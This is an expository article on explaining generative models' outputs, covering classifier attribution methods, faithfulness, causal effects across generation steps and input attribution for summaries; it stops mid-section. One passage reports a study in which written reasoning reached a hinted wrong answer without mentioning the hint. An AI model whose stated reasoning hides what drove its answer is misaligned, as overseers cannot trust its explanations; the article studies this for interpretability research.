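# Explaining the Output of Generative Models: Methods for Processes with Many Steps

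## How classifiers and generators work, and how classifiers are explained

Explaining a generated output means saying why a generative model, a program that writes text or makes images, produced it. This is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behavior of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Most of the field's methods date from when the system to explain was a classifier, which takes an input and returns a score for each answer on a fixed list. Generative models work in rounds. A language model adds one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through many small corrections. Each round is a *step*, and the sequence of intermediate states from the start to the finished output is the *trajectory*.

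Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, gives practical reasons for such explanations. Users steer generative systems through written prompts, so they need to know how a prompt affects the output. They also need to check the output, since text from a language model can be fluent but wrong.

### A classifier and its scores

A classifier is a function f from an input x to a list of scores. For *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained an image classifier on 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's last layer gives each class a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The network's internal weights are fixed after training, so the same photograph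 always gets the same scores. Computing them takes one pass through the layers, called a forward pass.

To explain a classification, a researcher picks one of these scores, usually the highest, and works out which parts of the input account for it. A part's *attribution* is a number that measures how much it contributed to the score.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used the case of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu, with sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction. An invented version of this case is small enough to work through by hand. Let s be the severity of the sneezing and h the severity of the headache, each between 0 and 1, and let the flu score be

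f(s, h) = 0.1 + 0.2s + 0.1h + 0.4sh.

The patient has both symptoms at full strength, so the score is 0.8. It would be 0.3 with only the sneezing, 0.2 with only the headache, and 0.1 with neither. Because of the last term, the two symptoms together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Neural networks contain many such interactions, and much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from how they divide the joint effect among the inputs.

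### Four ways to explain one score

Gradient saliency measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At the patient's values, the slope is 0.6 for sneezing and 0.5 for headache. Simonyan and colleagues did the same for photographs, computing the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel and drawing the results as a map. This takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. The maps bear some relation to the object in the picture. Simonyan and colleagues extended them with a color-segmentation program and located objects with 46.4% error in a 2013 competition, although the network had been trained without object positions. The winning entry, which was trained with them, had 29.9% error.

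A slope describes only how the score changes very close to the input. The two slopes in the flu case add up to 1.1, more than the whole score, so they can't be read as shares of it. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists other faults, including that shifting the input by a constant can change the attributions without changing the prediction. A common fix, integrated gradients, accumulates the slopes along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. With "no symptoms" as the baseline, it gives 0.4 for sneezing and 0.3 for headache, which add up to exactly the 0.7 rise in the score. For most inputs, however, it is unclear what the neutral baseline should be.

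LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes many variants with some parts missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. Removing or replacing part of an input to see what changes is called *perturbation*, and many methods use it.

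The flu case has four variants. Suppose the full input gets weight 1, the variants with one symptom ½, and the variant with none ¼. The best-fitting formula then has a coefficient of 0.47 for sneezing and 0.37 for headache. Its score for the patient is 0.76 instead of the true 0.80, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the interaction between the symptoms.

LIME has nonetheless exposed bad classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The method requires repeated computation, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes on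 their laptop.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The rule is to add the players one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all orders of arrival. Sneezing adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the headache, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The headache adds 0.1 or 0.5, which averages to 0.3. Starting from the base of 0.1, the two values lead exactly to 0.8. For M features the general formula is

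φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that add up feature by feature, only this one has three properties. The attributions sum to the actual score, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual weights can fail the first of these, as the 0.76 above shows.

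The formula is hard to use directly for two reasons. First, the number of sets doubles with every feature, to over a million for twenty features, so practical versions use only a sample of them. Second, most models cannot accept an input with missing features. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, fills in a missing feature by averaging over values it might have had, and usually treats the features as independent to keep this manageable. Setting severity to zero is a natural way to represent the absence of a headache, but there is no such obvious choice for a word in a sentence.

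A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different result, rather than giving attributions. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. A search program finds such a change by minimizing both the gap between the new score and the desired one and the distance from the original input. If the flu software reports flu when the score is above 0.5, halving the severity of the sneezing lowers the patient's score to that threshold. Reducing the headache alone would require a larger cut, of 0.6.

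The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. A raw distance, which counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the exam, produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. A distance scaled to the spread of each variable left the grade averages unchanged. For both Black students among the five examples, it returned a higher exam score and a change of race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the dependencies.

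Tiny alterations to an image can also change a classifier's output while the picture still shows the same thing. Such images are called adversarial examples. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore require a counterfactual image to be a realistic member of the new class as well as close to the original. They used a generative model to make such images and tested them on several classifiers. The share of attempts that ended in the intended class ranged from 45% to 99% across the trained networks.

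These methods all explain a single score that the model produces from a fixed input in one pass. LIME may call the classifier thousands of times, but each call is a complete run that returns a score. A generated paragraph comes with no such score, so anyone applying these methods to it must first choose a *scalarizer*, a function that turns the text into a number.

### Faithfulness

Sneezing has received the values 0.6, 0.47 and 0.4 for the same patient and the same score. All three are correct, but they measure different properties of f: how steeply the score changes with sneezing at this point, sneezing's weight in the straight line that best fits the score nearby, and how much sneezing adds to the score on average. Mistakes arise when someone treats one of these values as a measure of another property, or takes an explanation to describe a process that did not occur.

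*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A convincing explanation can be entirely unfaithful. For example, a second program trained on explanations that people wrote can supply a sensible reason for each of a model's decisions, with no guarantee that the reason reflects how the model made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

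They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which the two diverge. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given task and range of inputs.

Explanations also differ in scope. Zhao and colleagues call an explanation of a single prediction *local* and an explanation of how the model works overall *global*. A local explanation does not establish a global one, because it may not hold for other inputs. The slope for sneezing is 0.6 for the patient with a bad headache but 0.2 for a patient with no headache, so a doctor who used the first figure for the second patient would be wrong by a factor of three. Methods that examine a network's internal activity, such as the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites that activity as a few active features, can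 provide either kind of explanation.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often, so that frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Given the text so far, the model assigns a raw score to every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) point out in *Large Language Models* that this is ordinary classification, with tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next token, instead of the ten in the classic test of recognizing handwritten digits.

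*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example in which a customer-support system receives the words "refund order please" and has a vocabulary of four tokens, each naming an action. The raw scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, respectively.

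The program then uses these probabilities to choose a token. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token every time. *Sampling* draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. To do this, the program lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.5, it falls in the first stretch and the program looks up the order, while 0.7 falls in the second and the program escalates the case. The numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value, the seed. The run repeats exactly if the model, text, settings, seed and numerical conditions on the machine are all the same.

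The *temperature* T sets how adventurous the sampling is. The program divides the raw scores by T before it applies softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal give these figures for the same four scores:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
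| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. The probability of a complete output y = (y₁, …, y_T) given a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per step (T here is the number of tokens):

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

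If the system has chosen to look up the order, and the next token then has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.637 × 0.5, or about 0.32. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of twenty tokens, so even a natural sentence usually has a tiny probability. Researchers therefore mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum.

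### How a diffusion model makes an image

Earlier image generators produced an image in one pass, so they had no long trajectory to explain. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image, and is trained against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and it makes a new image by decoding a random code.

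Diffusion models start from the opposite process, the gradual ruin of an image. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the forward process adds a little random noise to a training image at each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. A shortcut gives the state at any step t directly:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e,

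where x₀ is the clean image, e is random noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Take a single pixel with value 0.5, a noise draw of 1, and a step at which aₜ is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.

During training, the network receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise that was added. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image. If the network predicts that the noise in that pixel is 0.9, the estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8, or about 0.58. Doing this for every pixel gives the *predicted final image*, which can be computed at every step.

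Generation runs the process backward from an image of pure random noise. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one reverse step as

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · (predicted final image) + √(1 − aₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ê + σₜ · z,

where ê is the network's estimate of the noise and z is a fresh random draw. In words, the program takes the current guess at the finished picture and puts back slightly less noise than there was before. Part of the noise it puts back is the network's own estimate and part can be new, in a proportion that σₜ sets.

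To let a user specify what an image should show, a text-to-image system uses a text encoder to convert the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network takes as an extra input. The network learns to use these vectors by training on images paired with captions. Its noise estimate depends on both the prompt and the noisy image. Because the network runs at every step, the prompt can affect the image throughout the process.

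Two kinds of sampler differ in their choice of σₜ. Ho and colleagues' sampler adds fresh noise at every step except the last, so two runs from the same starting noise can produce different pictures. Song and colleagues set σₜ to zero, which removes the random term, so with a fixed prompt the starting noise alone determines the picture. Both samplers can use the same trained network.

Song and colleagues mainly wanted to generate images faster. On the same graphics card, the older sampler took about 20 hours to make 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, while a GAN took less than a minute. Their deterministic sampler skipped most of the steps and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the older one. They also found that images made from the same starting noise shared their high-level features whether the sampler took few steps or many, but not when it added new noise along the way.

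## What changes when an output is produced in many steps

Explaining generated text arguably requires no new methods, since each step of a language model is a classification over its vocabulary. Walker and Ewetz (2025) infer in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method for classifiers can explain the choice of a single token. An analyst can then explain a 200-token answer by explaining each of its 200 classifications and adding up the results.

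### The case for adding up the steps

Attributions for individual steps can be added together because the log probability of an output is a sum with one term per step. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains this sum, using it as a scalarizer for the whole text. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for a sum of scores equals the sum of the attributions. If a prompt word receives 0.3 for the first token and 0.1 for the second, it receives 0.4 for the pair. The addition is exact as long as the analyst uses the same baseline throughout, keeps the generated tokens fixed and gives credit only to the prompt.

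Practice has largely followed this reasoning. *Inseq* (2023) is a software toolkit that applies attribution methods to generated sequences. The survey *Usable XAI* (2024) describes the same approach, which treats generation as a series of word-level classifications, attributes each output word to the input words, and combines the scores.

Each step is a classification, but the argument also assumes that the scores at the separate steps capture what the person wants explained, that the inputs to a step are the right things to credit, and that someone can use the total. It does not account for chance or give special weight to the steps that the rest depends on.

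### Choosing a score

Schneider observes that a classifier's label is a single decision, while a generative model makes many decisions, one for each aspect of its output. Someone may want to know why a letter is rude, why it is in French, or why it contains a wrong date. The log probability of the letter measures none of these. A rude letter could use many different words, so a change to the prompt can make this exact letter less likely but a rude letter more likely. The person asking therefore has to specify the *target of explanation*, the property that the analyst expresses as a number.

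Even for a single token, the explanation depends on which number is being explained. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to an open model's short answers to 120 factual questions, explaining each chosen token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. The three versions ranked the prompt tokens differently, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. One reason is that the probability depends on the scores of the other tokens as well as the chosen token's raw score. A prompt word that raises every token's score equally gets credit under the raw score and none under the other two.

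Some tokens are also hardly worth explaining. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives function words as an example, because they often depend little on the words before them. Yet according to *Usable XAI*, function words such as "the" and "is" often have much larger attribution scores than nouns and verbs, so a plain sum of the scores can mostly explain grammar. The survey's remedy is to normalize the scores before combining them. However, the normalized scores no longer add up to the change in log probability, and that property was the main reason for adding them.

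When a diffusion model generates an image, each denoising step estimates the noise in every pixel rather than performing a classification, so the analyst needs a scalarizer at each step as well as for the finished picture. Diffusion models that write text are closer to the classifier case. They start with every position of the answer blank and fill them in over several rounds, scoring possible tokens each time. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes a separate attribution for each round.

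### When outputs become inputs

After a language model generates its first token, its input includes its own output. In Nguyen's experiment, on average, 29% of the attribution went to tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the user's question, 10% to the operator's standing instructions, and the rest to formatting markers. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and generated tokens may well receive a larger share of the attribution in long texts.

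Nguyen calls it the *self-attribution fallacy* to conclude from such a map that the prompt mattered little. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the preceding French words help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". The fallacy matters in practice because someone who finds an invented fact in a summary may see most of the credit assigned to the summary's earlier words and never check which passage of the source document led to the error.

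The obvious fix is to leave the generated tokens in place but attribute the output only to the prompt. When Nguyen did this, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. But this method measures only what the prompt adds given the earlier output, and it can miss a lot, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1 if the prompt contains a certain word, and each has probability 0.5 if it doesn't. "Purrs" always follows "cat", and "barks" always follows "dog". The model writes "cat purrs", and someone asks why it wrote "purrs".

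At the second step, the input is the prompt plus "cat", and "purrs" has probability 1. If the analyst deletes the prompt word but keeps "cat", the probability is still 1, so the prompt word gets no credit. If the analyst deletes the prompt word and generates the output again from the beginning, "purrs" appears in 50% of runs instead of 90%.

Both results are correct, and they correspond to a standard distinction in the study of causes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of a change as its effect on the outcome when everything in between is free to respond. The controlled direct effect is what remains when the experimenter holds the intermediate variables at chosen values. Here the only intermediate variable is the first token:

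total effect on "purrs" = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

direct effect with the first token held at "cat" = 1 − 1 = 0.

The whole effect is therefore indirect. Pearl measures an indirect effect by withholding the cause while letting the intermediate variable behave as if the cause were present. In the example, the analyst removes the prompt word but still draws "cat" with probability 0.9. "Purrs" then appears in 90% of runs, 40 percentage points more than when the analyst only removes the word.

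Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis themselves. Similarly, a prompt instruction could make a word less likely in any given sentence while encouraging the kind of sentence in which the word is common. A direct effect can also depend on the value at which the intermediate variable is held. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug has no direct effect without aspirin and a positive one with it. In text, a direct effect measured after one opening may likewise not hold after another.

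The step-by-step method does capture the prompt word's full effect in the cat example if we add up both steps. The prompt word raises the log probability of "cat" by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and that of "purrs" after "cat" by 0. The total, 0.59, is exactly the change in the log probability of "cat purrs", so nothing is missing when the target is the whole output. The method misses effects when the target is only part of the output, such as the final answer or one doubtful claim, and people often ask about such parts.

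Walker and Ewetz found this gap in existing methods, which add up the credit from the steps that produced the selected tokens but discard any that falls on earlier generated tokens. They passed the discarded credit back to the prompt and tested this change with five attribution methods. For each test, they deleted prompt sentences in order of credit and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The change improved results in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on two other tasks. It makes no difference when the output is a single token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes several newer methods that also follow influence through intermediate tokens.

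Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, observed an indirect effect of this kind in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added hints favoring a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", to multiple-choice questions. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint therefore still affected the answer through the written reasoning after it was removed from the prompt.

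### Chance and the weight of each step

Amara and colleagues point out that because a generator samples its tokens, a new random seed can change the output and therefore the entire explanation. In the cat example, one run in ten produces "dog barks" even with the word in the prompt, and the word's credit for that output is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. Both attributions are correct, but each applies only to its own output.

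The review *Explainable Generative AI* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that an explanation should account for how a model produces families of plausible outputs and cannot consist in justifying a single one. A person who has received "cat purrs" can reasonably ask about that text, which has a definite probability both with the prompt word and without it. Kumarage and Saarela (2025), in *Explainability in Generative AI*, also note that classifier methods assume a fixed relation between input and output, but accept that these methods can still give useful insights into generative models.

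A few steps can affect the outcome much more than the others. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied the older model GPT-3.5 by taking one answer and generating many alternative continuations from each of its tokens. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the most likely outcome switched abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The last tokens of an answer are often almost certain given the text before them, so examining the step that produces the name is a poor way to find out why the model gave that answer. Adding up the steps does not single out token 34 either, because a token's weight in the sum depends on how much the prompt changes its log probability, and a token can greatly affect the rest of the text even when the prompt barely affects that token.

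In image generation, early steps should settle the layout and later ones the detail, because noise hides small features more than large ones. Suppose aₜ, which sets the mix of image and noise, is 0.01, as it might be early in generation. The noisy image is then the clean image multiplied by 0.1 plus the noise multiplied by about 0.995. If one pixel is 1 unit brighter than its surroundings, the difference is ten times weaker than the noise. If a patch of 100 by 100 pixels is brighter by the same amount, averaging over the patch reduces the noise a hundredfold, and the difference is ten times stronger than the noise that remains. The network can therefore respond to large shapes while fine detail is still lost in the noise. A sum over all steps would mix the prompt's effect on the layout with its effect on the texture of the fur. Text has no such fixed order, since the first token may be an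 uninformative "The" and a late "not" can reverse a verdict.

### Too many numbers to read

An answer of 1,000 tokens to a prompt of 500 tokens has 1,000 attribution maps. The first covers 500 tokens and the last 1,499, which makes 999,500 scores in all. *Inseq* includes tools that merge scores for parts of words into scores for words, and then into scores for sentences. Merging makes the result readable but can hide effects. A prompt word that raises the log probability of one sentence by 2 and lowers that of another by 2 gets a total score of zero, the same as a word with no effect.

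The totals can also be wrong. Integrated gradients should give attributions that add up to the change in the score. Nguyen tested a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and found a median discrepancy of 47% of the change with 200 points along the path from the baseline to the input. The choice of subnetworks switches abruptly along the path, and the slopes do not reflect these jumps. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the discrepancy to 17%. Even without this fix, the order of the attributions was useful, and on such a model it is more trustworthy than their sum. For 91% of the generated tokens, deleting inputs in order of attribution worked better than deleting them at random.

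Much of the argument still holds. Adding up the steps gives a correct measure of how the prompt affects the log probability of a whole output that the analyst holds fixed. For a one-token verdict such as "yes" or "no", the classifier's method applies almost unchanged. Classifier methods are also useful as components. For example, Walker and Ewetz run one at every step before they trace credit back to the prompt. But classifier methods cannot determine what the person wants to know, and for a generated output "What did this word do?" can mean at least three things.

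### Three questions about one output

One meaning, *fixed-output scoring*, is how a change affects the probability of the same output. For example, the analyst keeps "cat purrs", removes the prompt word and finds that the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prompt token's importance as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, here 0.59. *DeltaTrace* (2026) divides such a change among the input tokens. Because the text already exists, a language model can score all of it in one forward pass, whereas a diffusion model has to repeat the whole denoising process.

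An analyst can also study how a change affects the range of outputs by removing the word and generating many times. This is a form of *resampling*, which can also start from the middle of a text. Each completed generation is a *rollout*. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes an example with a word problem about a jigsaw puzzle. All five runs with the full prompt gave the answer 1. Without the puzzle's size and the players' speeds, one run in five gave a different answer, a rate of 0.2. With five runs, the rate can only change in steps of 0.2, so detecting small effects requires many more runs.

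In the cat example, both methods give a drop of 0.4, but only because "purrs" never appears without "cat". Suppose the alternative to "cat" is "kitten" instead of "dog", and "purrs" always follows "kitten" too. Removing the prompt word still lowers the probability of "cat purrs" from 0.9 to 0.5, but "purrs" now appears in every run, whether or not the prompt word is there. The prompt word only affects whether the output says "cat" or "kitten".

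Finally, someone may want to know what this particular run would have produced without the word. The answer depends on the random number that the program drew. In the original example, with "dog" as the alternative, suppose the model writes "cat" for draws from 0 to 0.9 when the word is present and from 0 to 0.5 when it is absent. Without the word, a draw of 0.3 would still have produced "cat purrs", while a draw of 0.7 would have produced "dog barks". The word made the difference in 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of all runs that produced "cat purrs".

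Pearl writes such a quantity as Y_x(u), the value that the outcome Y would take in situation u if the cause were set to x. Medical researchers can rarely observe both outcomes for one patient, because the same person would have to go through the test with and without the treatment. For a generator, u includes the random draws. An analyst who has recorded them can use *replayed noise*, which means rerunning the model with the same draws after the change.

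Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, recommend studying a single fixed text when the aim is to explain steps that a user might see. They add that resampling is significantly more expensive. An analyst can also combine the approaches, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) does by resampling a model's reasoning and separately measuring each sentence's direct effect on later ones. The choice depends mainly on the purpose:

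| Purpose | What to ask | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| See which parts of a document made an existing summary more likely | How does removing a part change the probability of this same summary? | Fixed-output scoring |
| Rewrite a prompt to get better results | How does the new wording change the range of outputs? | Resampling |
| Estimate how often an instruction leads to harmful answers | How does the rate of such answers change without it? | Resampling |
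| Decide whether an instruction made the difference in a past incident | What would this run have produced without it? | Replayed noise |

The answers can support different conclusions about the same system. Suppose "purrs" stands for a harmful reply and the prompt word for an operator's instruction, and the recorded draw was 0.3. In that incident, the user would have received the same reply without the instruction. The operator still has a strong reason to remove the instruction, because it raises the rate of harmful replies from 50% to 90%.

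## Tracing generated text to parts of the input

Suppose a language model has summarized a news article, and a reader wants to know which parts of the article led to one claim in the summary. An analyst can find out by removing parts of the article and measuring the effect on the claim. The analyst first chooses the stretch of output to explain and a scalarizer for it, and divides the input into units such as sentences. The analyst then runs the model on many versions of the input, each missing some units, and an attribution algorithm turns the results into one score per unit. The analyst can then split the highest-scoring units into smaller ones and repeat.

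*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that applies this procedure to summaries and to answers to questions about a supplied text. In one example, the highest-scoring phrases include "further skeletal remains", which appears almost word for word in the summary, and "M54", which appears there as "motorway". A search for matching words would have missed the link between "M54" and "motorway".

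### Choosing the stretch of output

The choice of which stretch of output to explain can change the result completely. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, to a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, which a model continued with the hobbies golf, hiking and cooking. The Shapley values for the city were 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The city had the largest effect of any input on both golf and hiking, but its three values add up to −0.07, so an analyst who explained the hobbies together would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

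*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for answers based on documents that lets the user select any run of consecutive tokens in the response. The tool measures the probability of the selected text while keeping the earlier part of the response fixed, so the scores reflect only the document's direct effect on the selected text.

Function words such as "a", which often depend little on the input, can also make it harder to evaluate an explanation. One common test gives the model only the words the explanation marks as important and checks whether its prediction stays the same. Amara and colleagues observe that when a token needs no explaining, any explanation can pass this test without telling the user much.

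### Turning the output into a number

When the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the mean log probability of the original output:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × [ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1})].

Here x is the input, with or without missing units, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original output. If the output is a single token, the sum has one term, the log probability of one class. Analysts use the same score for text classifiers. Taking the mean instead of the sum makes scores for short and long outputs comparable without changing the ranking of the input units for any one output.

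Take an output of two tokens and an input that contains sentences A and B. The simplest attribution algorithm, leave-one-out, removes one unit at a time and records how far S falls:

| Input | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | S | Score of the missing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.458 | |
| Without A | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.151 | 0.693 |
| Without B | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.570 | 0.112 |

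The score for A is ln(0.8/0.2)/2, or 0.693, so removing A halves the typical (geometric mean) probability per token. Removing B lowers it by only 11%.

This scalarizer needs access to the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, because removing a sentence can make an original token so improbable that it drops off a list of the likeliest ones. Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen lets the model write a new output from the shortened input and compares it with the original in one of several ways:

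| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The cosine of the angle between two vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts |
| BERTScore | How well the tokens of the two texts match, using vectors that depend on each token's context |
| BARTScore | The mean log probability that a second language model assigns to the original output after reading the new one |
| Entailment | The log-odds, according to a model trained to judge inferences, that one text follows from the other |

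Each of these scalarizers explains a somewhat different aspect of the output. In an illustration by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and answers, "She was born and raised in Houston". When part of the text is missing, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston" and scores only 0.4 out of 1, although the birthplace is the same. An entailment scalarizer that measured only whether the new answer follows from the old one should give it a high score.

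The choice of scalarizer affects how input units are ranked. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the rankings by embedding similarity and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.91. The text-only rankings had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking by log probability, probably in part because the log probability measures how probable the same text remains, while the text-only scalarizers measure how a newly generated text differs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the log probability where it is available, because its rankings also did well when tested with other scalarizers. BERTScore came closest to it among the text-only options.

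If the model samples its tokens, an input sentence that has no effect on the output can also score above zero by chance. MExGen's main experiments used greedy decoding, which avoids this problem, but the resulting explanations cover only greedy outputs. Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the probabilities of all the likely next tokens rather than just the token that was sampled.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) uses another text-only measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The same method also applies to models that edit images according to written instructions, where it measures the distance between images.

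### Choosing units and replacements

Tokens are often too small to serve as units. Amara and colleagues give the example of "Himalayas", which a tokenizer may split into "Himal" and "ayas", and suggest treating such fragments as a single player when computing Shapley values. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that even whole words are inefficient units for long texts. MExGen works with paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It uses a grammatical parser to cut sentences into phrases of at most ten words and leaves out punctuation and standing instructions.

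The analyst must also decide how to remove a unit. MExGen deletes it, but the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The output can then change because the input is unusual rather than because it lacks the deleted information.

Captum can instead replace a unit with something comparable. Replacing only "Palm" would produce the name of a city that does not exist, so Miglani and colleagues treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with "Seattle". They also suggest changing the city and state together to avoid combinations like "Seattle, FL".

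A score obtained by replacing part of the input always depends on the replacement. "Palm Coast" would probably have a smaller score for golf if the city replacing it were also known for golf. Captum can reduce this dependence by averaging over a list of replacements. In an example from Amara and colleagues, "park" in "My sister went to the park and saw a" could become "school" or "basement". A program can choose between such words by their distance in meaning from the original, but the analyst has to decide how large that distance should be, a choice Amara and colleagues call subjective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling the gaps with words from another language model and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

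### Computing and refining the scores

Leave-one-out needs only one run per unit, but it fails when the input repeats information. Suppose a third sentence, C, states the same fact as A, so that removing either one changes nothing and removing both lowers S by 0.693. Both sentences then get a score of zero, although the output depends on the fact they share.

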